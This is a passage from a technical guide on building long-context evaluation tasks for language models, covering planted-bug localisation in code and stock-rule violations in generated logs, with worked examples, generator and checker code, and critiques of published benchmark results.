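| Move the evidence next to the question | The loss comes from the distance between the two |
| Ask for the evidence word for word | The model cannot find or read the evidence |
| Hold the number of rivals fixed and state which one counts | The question has become ambiguous |
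| Record the length of the reasoning | The loss comes from less checking |

The short version with distractors must contain the same distractors as the long one, so its minimum length follows from the length equation. When shortening an existing input, the designer should cut only filler and then rerun the solver.

Recitation is most useful on the items a model got wrong. A model that can't recite the evidence probably never found it. If it recites the evidence perfectly, the designer can put the recited text in a fresh prompt with the question. If the model then answers correctly, the rest of the original input was interfering.

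## Building a bug localisation task

In a bug localisation task, the model reads code that contains one fault and names the faulty line. To separate the effect of length from that of distractors, the designer needs several versions of each item, all with the same single answer. Code suits this kind of test because the designer can run it to check the answer.

Designers ask the model to name the faulty line because a model can repair a program without finding the fault, so passing the tests is weak evidence that it knew which line was wrong. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), models were told to repair short programs with one to four single-line faults while changing as little as possible. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed the tests 76% of the time. But by the benchmark's measure, about 72% of Claude's edits were necessary, compared with 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex, which often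 rewrote much of the program.

The designer builds each item as follows:

1. Collect code that works.
2. Assemble it into an input of the target length.
3. Plant one fault and record its line number.
4. Confirm, with a parser or by running tests, that the change is a fault and that the input has no other.
5. Number the lines.
6. Ask the model for the faulty line.
7. Compare its answer with the recorded line.

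### Syntax errors in joined snippets

*Bug In the Code Stack* (2024), an early long-context test made from code, used a simple version of this procedure. It cleaned Python snippets with a static analyser, a program that checks code without running it, and joined them until they reached the target length. It then inserted one of seven syntax bugs, such as a missing colon or a mismatched bracket, at one of five depths. The model saw numbered lines and had to give the bug's line number and type.

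The table shows accuracy for three of the 11 models, all now obsolete, by input length in tokens.

| Model | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 91% | 79% | 84% | 78% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 84% | 79% | 72% | 61% | 46% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 73% | 67% | 50% | 23% | 18% |

Claude 3 Opus did as well as GPT-4o at 500 tokens, so the bugs were no harder for it and its collapse came entirely from the added code. GPT-4o's eight-point drop is much less certain. Each figure averages five depths with five iterations at each. Because 25 single answers could only produce multiples of 4%, each iteration must have covered several bugs, perhaps one of each type. Even if that gave 175 answers per length, chance could account for most of an eight-point difference.

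Python's parser, which checks whether code is grammatical, can find these bugs in a 16,000-token input in a fraction of a second, so a model that can run code doesn't have to read the input. Without tools, the task still measures how carefully a model reads a long text. But the joined snippets are unrelated, so the model can judge each one separately, and the reasoning depth stays close to one however long the input gets.

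The parser is more useful to the designer, who can run it before and after planting the bug. Deleting a comma from a list of numbers causes a syntax error, but deleting one from a list of quoted strings doesn't, because Python joins neighbouring strings into one. A parser usually stops at the first error, so the designer should restore the damaged line and run the parser again to rule out a second error. The generator should use the line it changed as the ground truth, since the parser may report a later line when a bracket or quotation mark is missing.

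### A logic error in a connected program

A program with a logic error runs but gives the wrong result. In the following example, a shop keeps its daily sales in a list.

```
 1  # Days are numbered from 0. Week 0 is days 0 to 6.
 2  def day_range(week):
 3      """Return the week's first and last day, both included."""
 4      first = week * 7
 5      return first, first + 6
 6
 7  def week_sales(sales, week):
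 8      """Return the sales for all seven days of the week."""
 9      first, last = day_range(week)
10      return sales[first:last]
11
12  def best_day(sales, week):
13      """Return the highest daily sales in the week."""
14      first, last = day_range(week)
15      return max(sales[d] for d in range(first, last + 1))
16
17  def weekly_average(sales, week):
18      """Return the average daily sales in the week."""
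19      return sum(week_sales(sales, week)) / 7
```

The fault is in line 10. A Python slice stops just before its second number, so `sales[first:last]` leaves out the seventh day. The slice should end at `last + 1`. If the week's sales are 3, 5, 4, 6, 4, 6 and 7, the average should be 5, but the program returns 4.

Line 15 is a near miss. Its `+ 1` is correct because Python's `range` stops just before its second number, but it looks like a mistake because line 5 already returns the last day.

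To explain the wrong average, a model has to trace the code from `weekly_average` to `week_sales` and then to `day_range`, where `last` is the seventh day. This chain of three functions gives the task a reasoning depth of three. The generator can increase the depth by inserting another function, such as one that shifts the range for a shop that opened midweek. A function that only passes on its arguments lengthens the chain but adds hardly any reasoning.

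Longer call chains seem to make code harder for models. In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025), models had to predict a program's inputs or outputs, and the problems they got wrong had longer call chains on average. Problems with longer chains probably differ in other ways too, such as size. A generator can keep size constant by removing as much filler as the longer chain adds.

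### Assembling the code to length

At about 16 tokens per line, a 128,000-token input holds around 8,000 lines of code. Joining snippets is the easiest way to produce that much, but most of it will be irrelevant to the fault. An existing codebase has real connections between its parts, but the designer can't choose its length or depth freely. The code may also have been in the model's training data, so the model could detect a planted fault by comparing the line with a memorised version.

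A practical compromise is to scatter a small connected program, like the one above, through thousands of lines of other code. Functions that format dates or send emails are neutral filler, while those that slice lists or loop over days are distractors. Some of the distractors should contain near misses.

The designer needs to run the tests again on the assembled file. If a joined snippet also defines a function called `day_range`, Python silently uses whichever definition comes last, and the file then has a fault that the generator didn't record. Giving every function a unique name prevents this.

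### Confirming that the change is a fault

Software engineers have long used mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to check whether its tests catch them. Some of these changes are harmless. For example, if the outer loop of a simple sorting routine runs one extra time, the output stays the same because the list is already sorted. A model asked to find the bug in that routine would be correct to say there is none.

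Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, therefore count a bug as valid only if the program still runs and fails at least one test. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* applies the same rule. Before planting bugs, it can also run the tests on the correct program and exclude any lines they don't execute, since no test could reveal a bug there. In the shop example, a test of `weekly_average` alone never runs line 15.

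A test can run a line without catching a bug in it. If the test for `best_day` used a week whose best day was Wednesday, it would still pass with the `+ 1` deleted from line 15. The sales figures above avoid this because the highest value falls on the last day.

For faults that span several lines, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* tries undoing every combination of some, but not all, of the changed lines, and keeps the fault only if the program still fails each time. Otherwise, some of the lines recorded as faulty would be harmless. It also places multiple faults in the same program a few lines apart so that they are less likely to interact.

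The designer also has to rule out other correct answers. Changing line 5 to return `first + 7` would fix the weekly average, as correcting line 10 would, but it would also make `best_day` include an eighth day. Without `best_day` and the description in line 3, either line could be the wrong one. The generator can look for such cases by trying the same kinds of small change on each of the other lines and rerunning the tests. If any change makes all the tests pass, the generator should discard the item or accept both lines.

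### Underspecified bugs

Tests tell the designer that a line is wrong, but the model may not have the information to work this out. If a function multiplies a price by 0.9, nobody can tell whether that is a fault without knowing the intended discount. Such a bug is underspecified. The designer can avoid it in several ways:

- Use only syntax errors or lines that contradict other code in the input.
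- Describe the intended behaviour, in the prompt or in comments.
- Give the model a failing test, with the expected and actual results.
- Write a bug report like one a user might send.

In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), adding a bug report improved results on complex projects. It also made every model's repeated answers to the same prompt more consistent.

The choice of prompt also affects how much work the model has to do. If the prompt is "`weekly_average` returns 4 for this week and should return 5", the model can start at that function and follow its calls. "One line in this file is wrong" is a find-any question, so the work grows with the length of the file.

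Who writes the bugs also matters. Choi and colleagues trained a model to plant and repair bugs, using tests as the only check that a bug was valid. As training went on, the model got better at repairing bugs written by models and worse at repairing bugs written by people. They attribute this to the model increasingly planting bugs that break tests but don't resemble real mistakes. In their benchmark, human annotators planted bugs such as wrong constants, missing edge cases and off-by-one errors. A program can also plant these kinds of bugs from a fixed list.

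### Numbering the lines and scoring the answer

A model that has to give a line number for unnumbered code must count the lines, which is a separate skill from finding the bug. Numbering the lines adds a few tokens to each, which the designer should include in the input's length. Asking the model to quote the faulty line makes numbers unnecessary, but the quote is ambiguous when two lines are identical, as lines 9 and 14 are in the example. If the model gives both the number and the text, the designer can tell whether a wrong number was only a slip.

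The designer should record wrong answers too. A model that answers 15 was probably misled by the near miss, while one that answers 5 followed the chain to its end but didn't check the other function that uses it.

Some of the inputs should contain no fault. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) paired more than 750 files that had known security flaws with their repaired versions. A model that reports a flaw in every file would find many of the real ones, but would also raise false alarms on the repaired files.

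### Harmless edits that lose the fault

The largest study of this kind tests whether models can still find a fault after edits that don't affect it. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, gave ten models 750,013 fault localisation tasks made from more than 1,300 Java and Python programs. Each program comes with a written description of what it should do. The programs have at least 50 lines and average about 250, or roughly 4,000 tokens, so the study tests how well models read code rather than how they handle long contexts.

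Haroon and colleagues planted one of four single-line faults in each program, told the model that the code gave incorrect output, and asked it to identify the faulty line. The first version of the study, *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?* (2025), covered about 575,000 tasks and nine models. The table shows the results for two of those models on Python programs.

| Fault | Example | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
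|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped arithmetic operator | `a + b` becomes `a - b` | 86% | 68% |
| Misplaced return | The function ends before it has processed every item | 83% | 75% |
| Off-by-one | `range(n)` becomes `range(n+1)` | 16% | 14% |
| Swapped Boolean operator | "and" becomes "or" | 10% | 7% |

Whenever a model located a fault, Haroon and colleagues edited the program without changing its behaviour and asked the same model to find the fault again. They added dead code (code that never runs), wrote misleading comments, gave variables misleading names, reordered the functions in Java programs, and combined some of these edits. In the published version of the paper, the models failed to find the fault again in 78% of cases.

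In the first version, models found the fault again 29% of the time after edits that introduced misleading variable names, 25% after misleading comments, 19% after dead code and 16% after all three together.

The position of the fault also mattered. Haroon and colleagues found that 60% of the faults the models located in the first version were in the first quarter of the file, and 13% were in the last quarter.

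### Three weaknesses in the design

Haroon and colleagues kept a task if at least one model located the planted line, and treated the rest as underspecified. This filter removes faults that can't be found from the description, but it also removes faults that were too hard for every model. Because they didn't use tests to confirm that each planted change was a fault, the filter can keep a harmless change if one model happens to pick the altered line because it looks odd. The other models are then marked wrong for what may be sound reasoning. Off-by-one changes are the most likely to be harmless, which may partly explain the low scores on them.

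The 78% also lacks a baseline. Haroon and colleagues edited only the programs on which a model had already succeeded, and did not report rerunning the model on the unedited versions. A model that finds a given fault half the time would miss it in half of second runs even without an edit. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* found that answers vary between runs even with the same prompt and temperature (the setting that controls randomness).

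Chance variation between runs could explain much of the reported loss. In the first version, models missed 74% of the faults before any harmless edits. If every model had the same 26% chance of finding every fault, they would lose 74% of their successes when rerun on the unedited programs, not far from the 81% reported after the edits. The real loss on a rerun must be lower, because some faults were much easier than others. Claude, for example, found 86% of one kind and 10% of another.

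On Python programs, models found 43% of the faults again after one edit and 28% after eight copies of that edit. Random variation can't explain this drop, so the edits do have an effect, but measuring its size would require rerunning the models on the unedited programs.

The position result has a different problem, because 60% and 13% are shares of the faults the models found, not success rates. Haroon and colleagues chose random locations within each quarter of the file but don't report how many faults they planted in each. Suppose the models found 1,000 faults, 600 of them in the first quarter and 130 in the last. If each quarter had 2,500 planted faults, the success rates would be 24% and 5%. With 5,000 in the first quarter and 1,300 in the last, they would be 12% and 10%. The number planted may differ between quarters, since the generator can't plant an off-by-one fault in a quarter that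 has no loop. Their published code counts hits and misses by position, so anyone who reruns it can work out the rates.

Line counting may further exaggerate the effect of position. In the published code, each task stores the program as plain text without line numbers, along with the number of the faulty line. If the model receives the program in that form, it has to count lines, and it is more likely to miscount at line 230 than at line 20. One model, Qwen-QwQ, sometimes gave line numbers beyond the end of the file. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, but miscounting could also explain it. Dead code moves the fault down the file, so miscounting could also cause some of the drop in accuracy after harmless edits.

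Sovrano and colleagues controlled for position better. They moved the same vulnerable lines to different positions in files of different sizes, because real files vary unevenly in size and in where their flaws occur, which could distort a comparison. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, still tended to miss flaws near the end of larger files. This supports the direction of Haroon and colleagues' result, though all the models Sovrano and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier.

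### WitnessGym: execution length against code rewrites

*WITNESSGYM* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varies two settings together and tests coding agents, which are models that can search a codebase, edit files and run programs. The agent receives a Java project, a description of the bug and the bug's location, so it does not have to find the bug. It must write a test that exposes it.

Qi and colleagues' construction method would work equally well for localisation. They ran each project's existing tests and logged which functions each test executed. An AI agent then planted a bug in one of those functions, and a program checked that the test passed on the original project and failed on the altered one. About 63% of the attempts passed these checks, leaving 1,300 cases for $16,500, or about $13 each. The existing test proves that the bug is real, and they remove its contents before the evaluation.

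The planted bugs also looked realistic, at least to other models. Two models compared 700 of them with 700 historical bugs from the same projects and had to pick the historical one in each pair. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues added obvious signs of artificial editing to 100 of the planted bugs, the two models were right 92% and 85% of the time.

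To test length and depth, Qi and colleagues used a single type of bug, a condition that sends valid inputs down the wrong path. They used 25 cases for each combination of four lengths and four depths. Length is the number of different functions that the original test executes. Depth is the number of times an AI agent rewrote the code around the bug while keeping the bug intact, for example by inserting a helper function or passing a value through an extra container.

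The table shows how often two of the six agents succeeded when they also received the list of executed functions.

| Setting | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 functions | 80% | 76% |
| 41–70 functions | 76% | 68% |
| 71–120 functions | 64% | 56% |
| 121–150 functions | 52% | 40% |
| 1 rewrite | 80% | 72% |
| 3 rewrites | 68% | 60% |
| 5 rewrites | 65% | 57% |
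| 10 rewrites | 59% | 51% |

Each row averages over the other setting, so the table doesn't show whether length and depth make each other's effects worse. Each figure should be based on 100 cases, which would make Codex's fall from 80% to 52% too large to be due to chance. But the 48 success rates that Qi and colleagues report by length, for six agents with and without the list of functions, are all multiples of four. With 100 cases any whole percentage is possible, and the rates by depth aren't limited in this way. Qi and colleagues don't explain the pattern, so the direction of the effect, which was the same for all six agents, is more reliable than its size.

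When a test executes more functions, the agent has to reproduce more program behaviour to trigger the bug. The amount of available text doesn't change, because the agent can search the whole project in every case. Longer executions also come from different tests, which may be more complicated in other ways. In a larger sample of 900 cases, giving the agent the list of functions involved raised success by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

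Rewriting the code makes it longer as well as more tangled. The average change to the project grew from 65 lines after one rewrite to 244 after ten, nearly all in one or two files. That is little compared with a whole project, so the extra steps probably matter more than the extra lines, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. To use these cases for localisation, a designer would withhold the bug's location, put a fixed amount of the project's code in the prompt, and remove as many lines of unrelated code as each added rewrite introduces.

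## Building a task of finding rule violations in logs

A log is a file in which a program records events as they happen, such as a delivery, a login or a restart. A line in a log can break a rule and still look normal. For example, "Shipped 1 of A" is an error if the warehouse had no A in stock at that moment. The model has to work out the stock from earlier lines, and the designer controls how many of those lines there are and what comes between them.

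The rule that stock never falls below zero is an **invariant**, meaning that it must hold at every point in the log. The model's task is to name the first line that breaks this rule.

### Four kinds of invariant

Invariants differ in how much of the past a solver has to remember to check them.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the solver has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| One line | No shipment is larger than 50 units | Nothing |
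| Pair of lines | Every file that opens closes within ten minutes | Which files are open, and since when |
| Running total | Stock never falls below zero | The current stock of every item |
| Order across processes | No server acts on a message before another server has sent it | Which events came before which, on every server |

A rule that can be checked one line at a time only tests whether the model reads every line. That makes it a useful baseline, like the task of finding syntax errors in joined snippets of code.

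A pair rule links two lines, which the generator can place any distance apart. If the rule is only that every open file must eventually close, no unfinished log can break it, because the missing close might come on the next line. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes how *runtime verification*, the practice of checking a system while it runs, handles such cases. A monitor should return "false" only if every possible continuation of the log violates the rule, and should otherwise return "true" or "inconclusive". For the open file, it would always return "inconclusive". To make a missing close count as a violation, the designer can add a deadline or tell the model that the log is complete. The prompt should also ask for the line that opened the file, since the missing close has no line of its own.

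*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tested how the distance between two events affects a model's judgement. The logs consisted of random observations, such as a red oval seen alongside a deer at step 5. The model had to decide whether one given event occurred and another followed it at some later point, with 1 to 1,000 steps between them. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about ten steps and fell to near chance. Frontier models stayed accurate as the gap widened, but they too became less accurate when the rule allowed 16 alternative sequences of events. None of the models was newer than 2025. The log got longer as the gap widened, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distance from that of length.

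Another of their experiments controls for this better by keeping the log at 500 steps and the gap at ten while raising the number of rules to check from 1 to 20. Accuracy fell as rules were added, most clearly for the smaller models.

Alamdari and colleagues made the events random so that a model couldn't rely on patterns learned in training. In a real business log, a payment usually follows an invoice, so a model trained on such logs may answer correctly without finding the payment. A generated stock log should use random quantities for the same reason.

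### A stock log with one violation

The following log covers one hour in a warehouse with two items. The question is which line first takes any item's stock below zero.

```
 1  09:00  stocktake: A 5, B 4
 2  09:05  heartbeat: gateway up
 3  09:11  received 3 of A
 4  09:14  shipped 3 of B
 5  09:20  shipped 6 of A
 6  09:26  received 2 of B
 7  09:30  heartbeat: gateway up
 8  09:37  shipped 2 of A
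 9  09:41  shipped 1 of B
10  09:48  shipped 1 of A
11  09:55  received 4 of A
12  10:00  stocktake: A 3, B 2
```

| Line | Change to A | Stock of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 5 |
| 3 | +3 | 8 |
| 5 | −6 | 2 |
| 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 |
| 11 | +4 | 3 |

The answer is line 10. Line 8 is a near miss, because it empties the shelf without breaking the rule.

Wrong answers can also suggest what mistake the model made. A model that answers 5 probably overlooked the delivery in line 3, since without it, subtracting six from five units gives a negative stock. One that answers 8 may have treated zero as a violation. A model that finds no violation may have added the two items together, because their combined stock never drops below one, or it may have looked only at the stocktakes, which are both positive.

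Whether the log breaks the rule depends on the order of its lines. If the delivery in line 11 had come before the shipment in line 10, the rule would have held throughout, and the final stocktake would still show three units of A. A solver who only adds up all the changes can't tell these two logs apart.

Heartbeat lines, which only report that a machine is running, are neutral filler. Lines about item B are distractors if the question names item A, but the model has to check them too if the question asks about any item.

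### The generator

The generator builds a log like this one in six steps:

1. Simulate a correct warehouse. The program keeps each item's stock in memory, draws deliveries and shipments at random, and skips any shipment larger than the stock.
2. Write a record of every event, with its time, item and quantity.
3. Plant a violation by changing one record.
4. Replay the records with a checker. Keep the log only if the rule fails at exactly one line, and store that line as the ground truth.
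5. Add near misses, other items and heartbeats.
6. Run the checker again, then number the lines and write them out as text.

In the simulated version of the example, line 8 shipped one unit of A, and A's stock went from 5 to 8, 2, 1 and 0. The generator changed that quantity to two, which pushed the stock below zero at line 10. The ground truth therefore has to come from the replay, unlike in the bug localisation task, where it is the line the generator changed.

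The checker takes only a few lines of code:

```
def violations(records):
    stock, broken = {}, []
    for line, item, change in records:
        stock[item] = stock.get(item, 0) + change
        if stock[item] < 0:
            broken.append(line)
    return broken
```

The opening stock enters as a first change of +5 for A and +4 for B, and the function returns `[10]`. The designer should write the checker separately from the simulator, because an error in code they share would go unnoticed. Logic Haystacks used a theorem prover for the equivalent check.

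Without the delivery in line 11, A's stock would stay negative and every later shipment of A would count as another violation. The designer can discard such logs or accept only the first violating line as the answer.

Stocktakes need a second check because planting a violation can change the correct count. The simulated log ended with a count of four units of A, and the planted change makes the correct count three. If the generator left the four in place, the log would contain two faults. The delivery in line 11 keeps the stocktake from being −1, which would reveal the violation to anyone who searched for a minus sign.

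Near misses are easy to create by drawing a shipment equal to the current stock, or a large one straight after a delivery. But an extra shipment of A lowers A's stock in every later line and can create a new violation much later in the log, so the checker has to run again in step 6.

The log from step 2 is also worth keeping for the test. It contains no violation and differs from the faulty log only in the quantity in line 8 and the last count of A. A model that always reports some line as a violation will get such logs wrong.

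A language model could write more varied logs than this simulator, but it would make mistakes in the arithmetic. *PersonaLedger* (2026), which generates bank transactions for invented people, reports that models writing freely often fail to keep balances consistent. It instead has the model propose each transaction while a program tracks the account and enforces the rules.

*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) used a language model to turn 90 published reports of computer failures into structured descriptions and then write a simulator for each. The simulators produced the logs. The material had to pass checks by programs and models several times in a row, because material accepted after one pass often failed the next.

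They also guarded against an easy mistake, which is to base the ground truth on simulated events that never appear in the log, such as a silent hardware fault. In the warehouse, an unrecorded theft might push the true stock below zero, but no reader of the log could know it. The ground truth must therefore come from the written log alone.

### Stocktakes limit the depth but not the work

Without stocktakes, checking A's stock at the end of a log means adding up every change to A since the beginning. The reasoning depth then grows with the length of the log, which is also a problem in NeedleBench's family puzzles.

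Long chains of updates are very hard for models that can't write out their steps. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a list of points that three people gained, lost or passed to one another, and asked for one person's final score, with replies limited to 16 tokens. Accuracy was 44% with three updates and under 1% with 100. On lists of three to seven updates, accuracy rose from 32% to 88% when the models were told to write out their steps and had 512 tokens to do so.

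In one respect, this task is easier than checking an invariant, because the final score doesn't depend on the order of the updates. Hou and colleagues also asked for scores partway through a list, which is closer to checking an invariant. Accuracy was 53% for the score after a person's first update, 36% after the second and 30% after the third. Some errors occurred because replies reached the 16-token limit.

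Regular stocktakes limit how many changes a solver must add up to find an item's stock at any line. If the generator writes the item's current stock after every ten updates to it, and the prompt states that these counts are correct, the solver never has to add up more than ten changes, whether the log has 500 lines or 50,000. The designer can therefore lengthen the log while holding this depth constant, or change the depth at a fixed length by varying the spacing of the stocktakes.

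The closest published task to the stock log gives some evidence that this helps. In *Where Should the Code Go?*, Saluru, Song and Kumaran (2026) gave models a history of 12, 36 or 72 deliveries and orders, followed by a schedule of 12 future events. In their warehouse, stock cannot fall below zero, and any demand it can't meet is a lost sale. Among other things, the model had to give the time of the first lost sale in the schedule, which is when the warehouse would have broken the stock rule if it had tried to ship anyway.

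They presented the history in three ways. The raw version included late reports and reports that were later corrected. In the sorted version, a program had removed the outdated reports and put the events in order. The last version gave only the exact current stock. The table shows how often the model answered every question about the schedule correctly.

| Model | Raw reports | Sorted events | Current stock |
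|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.8% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.6% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.5% | 73.4% | 94.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 55.7% | 64.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

Sonnet 4.6 hardly needed help with histories this short. For GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku, most of the gain came from sorting the events, and the stocktake added about as little as the drift the researchers saw when they repeated the same test days later. Only gpt-oss-120b clearly benefited from the stocktake. The last version also removed the history from the input, whereas a stocktake line in a log leaves the earlier lines in place.

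Stocktakes limit the depth but not the total work. Answering a named-target question such as "Does A's stock fall below zero between the 9:00 and 10:00 stocktakes?" takes at most ten additions, however long the log is. To answer a find-any question such as "Which line first breaks the rule?", the model has to check every item in every stretch between stocktakes until it reaches the violation.

A log with 20,000 updates of about 20 tokens each takes 400,000 tokens, which fits easily into current context windows. If the model writes ten tokens of bookkeeping per update, its reasoning takes 200,000 tokens, far more than most tests allow. A model could stay under the limit by tracking the stock without writing it down, but Hou and colleagues' results suggest that it would make many mistakes.

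The position of the violation also affects how much of the log a solver has to read. A solver that reads in order can stop at line 300 of a 50,000-line log if the violation is there. The generator should spread violations evenly over the log, and the designer should compare logs of different lengths with violations at the same relative position.

### Order across processes

When several machines write to one log, the lines may not be in the order the events happened. In an example from Saluru and colleagues, a warehouse holds two units, receives five, and then gets an order for six, which it can fill with one unit left over. If the delivery report arrives after the order report, someone who reads only as far as the order will conclude that the warehouse sold two units and lost four sales.

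Timestamps don't always solve this, because clocks on different machines can show different times. A **vector clock** replaces the time with a list of counters, one for each process (a running program). Each process adds one to its own counter at every event. When it receives a message, it also raises its other counters to the sender's values wherever those are higher.

Georgiev, Hydher and colleagues, in *How Do LLMs Reason About Distributed Systems Logs?*, generated logs from four processes called Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. These lines are from their examples:

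```
Alice SEND_EVENT VC=[2,0,0,0]
Bob RECEIVE_EVENT VC=[2,2,0,0]
Dave CHECKPOINT VC=[0,0,0,3]
```

The counters are in the order Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave. One event came before another if none of its counters is higher than the other's and at least one is lower. Alice's event came before Bob's because their first counters are both 2 and her second counter, 0, is lower than his, 2. Bob's first counter is 2 because he had heard of Alice's second event, directly or through someone else. Bob's and Dave's events are **concurrent**, meaning that neither could have influenced the other, because Bob's first two counters are higher than Dave's but his last is lower. A checker for the rule "no process receives a message before another has sent it" would compare each receipt with its sending in the same way.

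Georgiev and colleagues didn't plant violations of such a rule. They asked three questions that depend on comparing clocks:

- **Counting concurrent pairs.** How many pairs of events in the log are concurrent?
- **Latest consistent cut.** A cut picks one event from each process, as a snapshot of the whole system. It is consistent if it includes no receipt of a message without its sending. The model has to give the vector clocks of the latest such cut, which are 16 numbers.
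- **Latest recovery line.** This is the latest consistent cut made only of checkpoints, the points at which a process saved its state. Suppose Bob saved his state after receiving a message that Alice sent after her last save. Restarting both from those saves would leave Bob remembering a message that Alice had never sent, so at least one of them has to go further back.

The simulator that wrote the logs also computed the answers. The 26 logs ranged from 100 to 50,000 events. The table shows the number of logs for which each of five chat products gave exactly the right answer.

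| Question | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent pairs | 25 | 25 | 25 | 22 | 0 |
| Consistent cut | 26 | 26 | 24 | 14 | 14 |
| Recovery line | 25 | 25 | 25 | 12 | 3 |

The first three products made eight errors in 234 answers, all on logs of at most 2,000 events, and made none on logs of 5,000 events or more. On the runs they solved, they loaded the log as a file, wrote a short script and reported its result, so a longer log made little difference to the model.

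DeepSeek's chat product couldn't run code, and it got no count right even on the logs of 100 events. Such a log has 4,950 pairs and fits easily into any modern context window, so length can't explain the failure. Georgiev and colleagues attribute it to the amount of computation. That is probably right for the method DeepSeek tried, but the task has a much shorter solution. The counters in Bob's clock above add up to four, one for Bob's event and three for the events that came before it. Adding up the counters on every line and subtracting one per line therefore gives the number of ordered pairs, and the rest of the 4,950 pairs are concurrent. For 100 events this takes about 100 short sums, which a reasoning model could write out. DeepSeek's score of zero therefore partly reflects its failure to find a better method.

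The consistent cut question is easier than it appears. Every message received in these logs also has its sending recorded, so the complete log is a consistent cut and the answer is always the last event of each process. A model can copy these events from the end of the file without comparing any clocks. All 14 of DeepSeek's correct cuts consisted of these last events, while it found only three recovery lines. A designer could make the question harder by ending Alice's part of the log early, as if her machine had lost its connection. Some of the messages the others received from her would then have no recorded sending, and the model would have to go back to earlier events to find a consistent cut.

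### Code execution as a way around the context

These results suggest that running code makes the difference, but the comparison can't establish this because DeepSeek's product also differs from ChatGPT in its model, the file sizes it accepts and probably its hidden instructions. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no model both with and without code. They also ran seven open-weight models without tools on the 22 logs of up to 5,000 events, and none produced a correct count. Those models had at most 70 billion parameters, so they may be weaker than the commercial ones for reasons other than the lack of tools.

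Gemini comes closest to allowing a comparison within one product, because it wrote code in only some runs. Its errors came from the runs without code. But the use of code was left to Gemini, which may have skipped it on the questions it was least able to interpret.

Saluru and colleagues tested models on their stock histories with and without the ability to run code. On the raw reports, access to code execution raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 57% to 92% and GPT-5.4's from 98% to 100%. GPT-5.4 mini did not use the tool in 107 of 576 requests. It answered 87% of those correctly, compared with 97% when it used the tool.

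Their study also shows how much a product's interface can matter apart from code. When they forced DeepSeek V4 Flash to reply through a fixed answer form, its accuracy on sorted histories was 2%, compared with 99% when it could choose how to reply. The forced form cut its reasoning from about 1,700 tokens to 32. Differences between chat products could easily hide an effect of this size.

Code helps because the log never has to enter the model's context. The checker above is the same few lines for 50,000 events as for 12, and the model only has to read the rule, look at the log's format and write the loop. With tools allowed, the stock log mostly tests whether the model understood the rule.

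This no longer holds when a program can't interpret the lines. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks and tested it on versions up to 64 times longer. On tasks a program could solve, such as following links in a graph, models that wrote code over a stored input generalized to the longer versions. They struggled when each entry needed judgement, as in sorting questions by topic, unless the code could also send pieces of the text to other model calls.

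A designer who wants to test reading while letting the model use code can therefore write the events as varied prose. For example, "The night shift found the last two crates of A damaged and threw them out" lowers the stock by two, but a search for "shipped" would miss it. The underlying records stay the same, so the checker still provides the ground truth.

The best approach may be to have a model label the events in a log and a program apply the rules to the labels. Alamdari and colleagues had models audit the actions of other AI agents in three simulated environments, including a delivery company with rules about the order of packages. A small model that only labelled each step, paired with such a program, did better than much larger models that judged the whole log themselves. Giving the large models perfect labels didn't reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble applying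 the rules over time rather than reading individual lines.

### Other log and ledger tasks

Little published work covers finding violations of a stated rule in long generated logs. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply language models to software logs. About two-thirds of the entries concern parsing, which separates the fixed and variable parts of a line, or anomaly detection, which flags unusual activity. Anomaly detection is a different task from finding rule violations, because an unusual event may break no rule and a violation such as "shipped 1 of A" may look ordinary.

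Many earlier log tests were also very short. Iakovlev and colleagues list benchmarks whose questions need a single log entry, and others that use windows of at most 20 lines. Their own logs average 56,000 lines, but the model must summarize the failure, and another model grades the summary. Georgiev and colleagues' second set of logs covers faults in a wireless network and tests knowledge of a protocol more than bookkeeping.

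Saluru and colleagues note that existing inventory benchmarks test how well a model decides what to order, not whether it can replay a ledger. Their own histories have at most 72 events, which is far too short to test how models handle long contexts.

Ma and colleagues excluded the event logs that companies keep of their business processes, so there could be work on rule checking in that area. One example is *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), which tests whether models can spot violations of ordering rules, such as a loan moving to its next stage before the customer accepts the offer. The violations are in hand-built process diagrams, so the model never has to search a log for them.

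## Checking that the task requires the reasoning it is meant to test

The checkers for the bug task and the log task prove that every item has exactly one right answer, but not that a model has to reason to find it. A designer can find most shortcuts with five checks on a hundred or so items before running the full grid.

| What the model gets | What a bad result means | Result for a sound task |
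|---|---|---|
| The question with no text | The model already knows the answer or can guess it | Chance |
| The question and the evidence alone | The problem is too hard, or ambiguous, at any length | Close to 100% |
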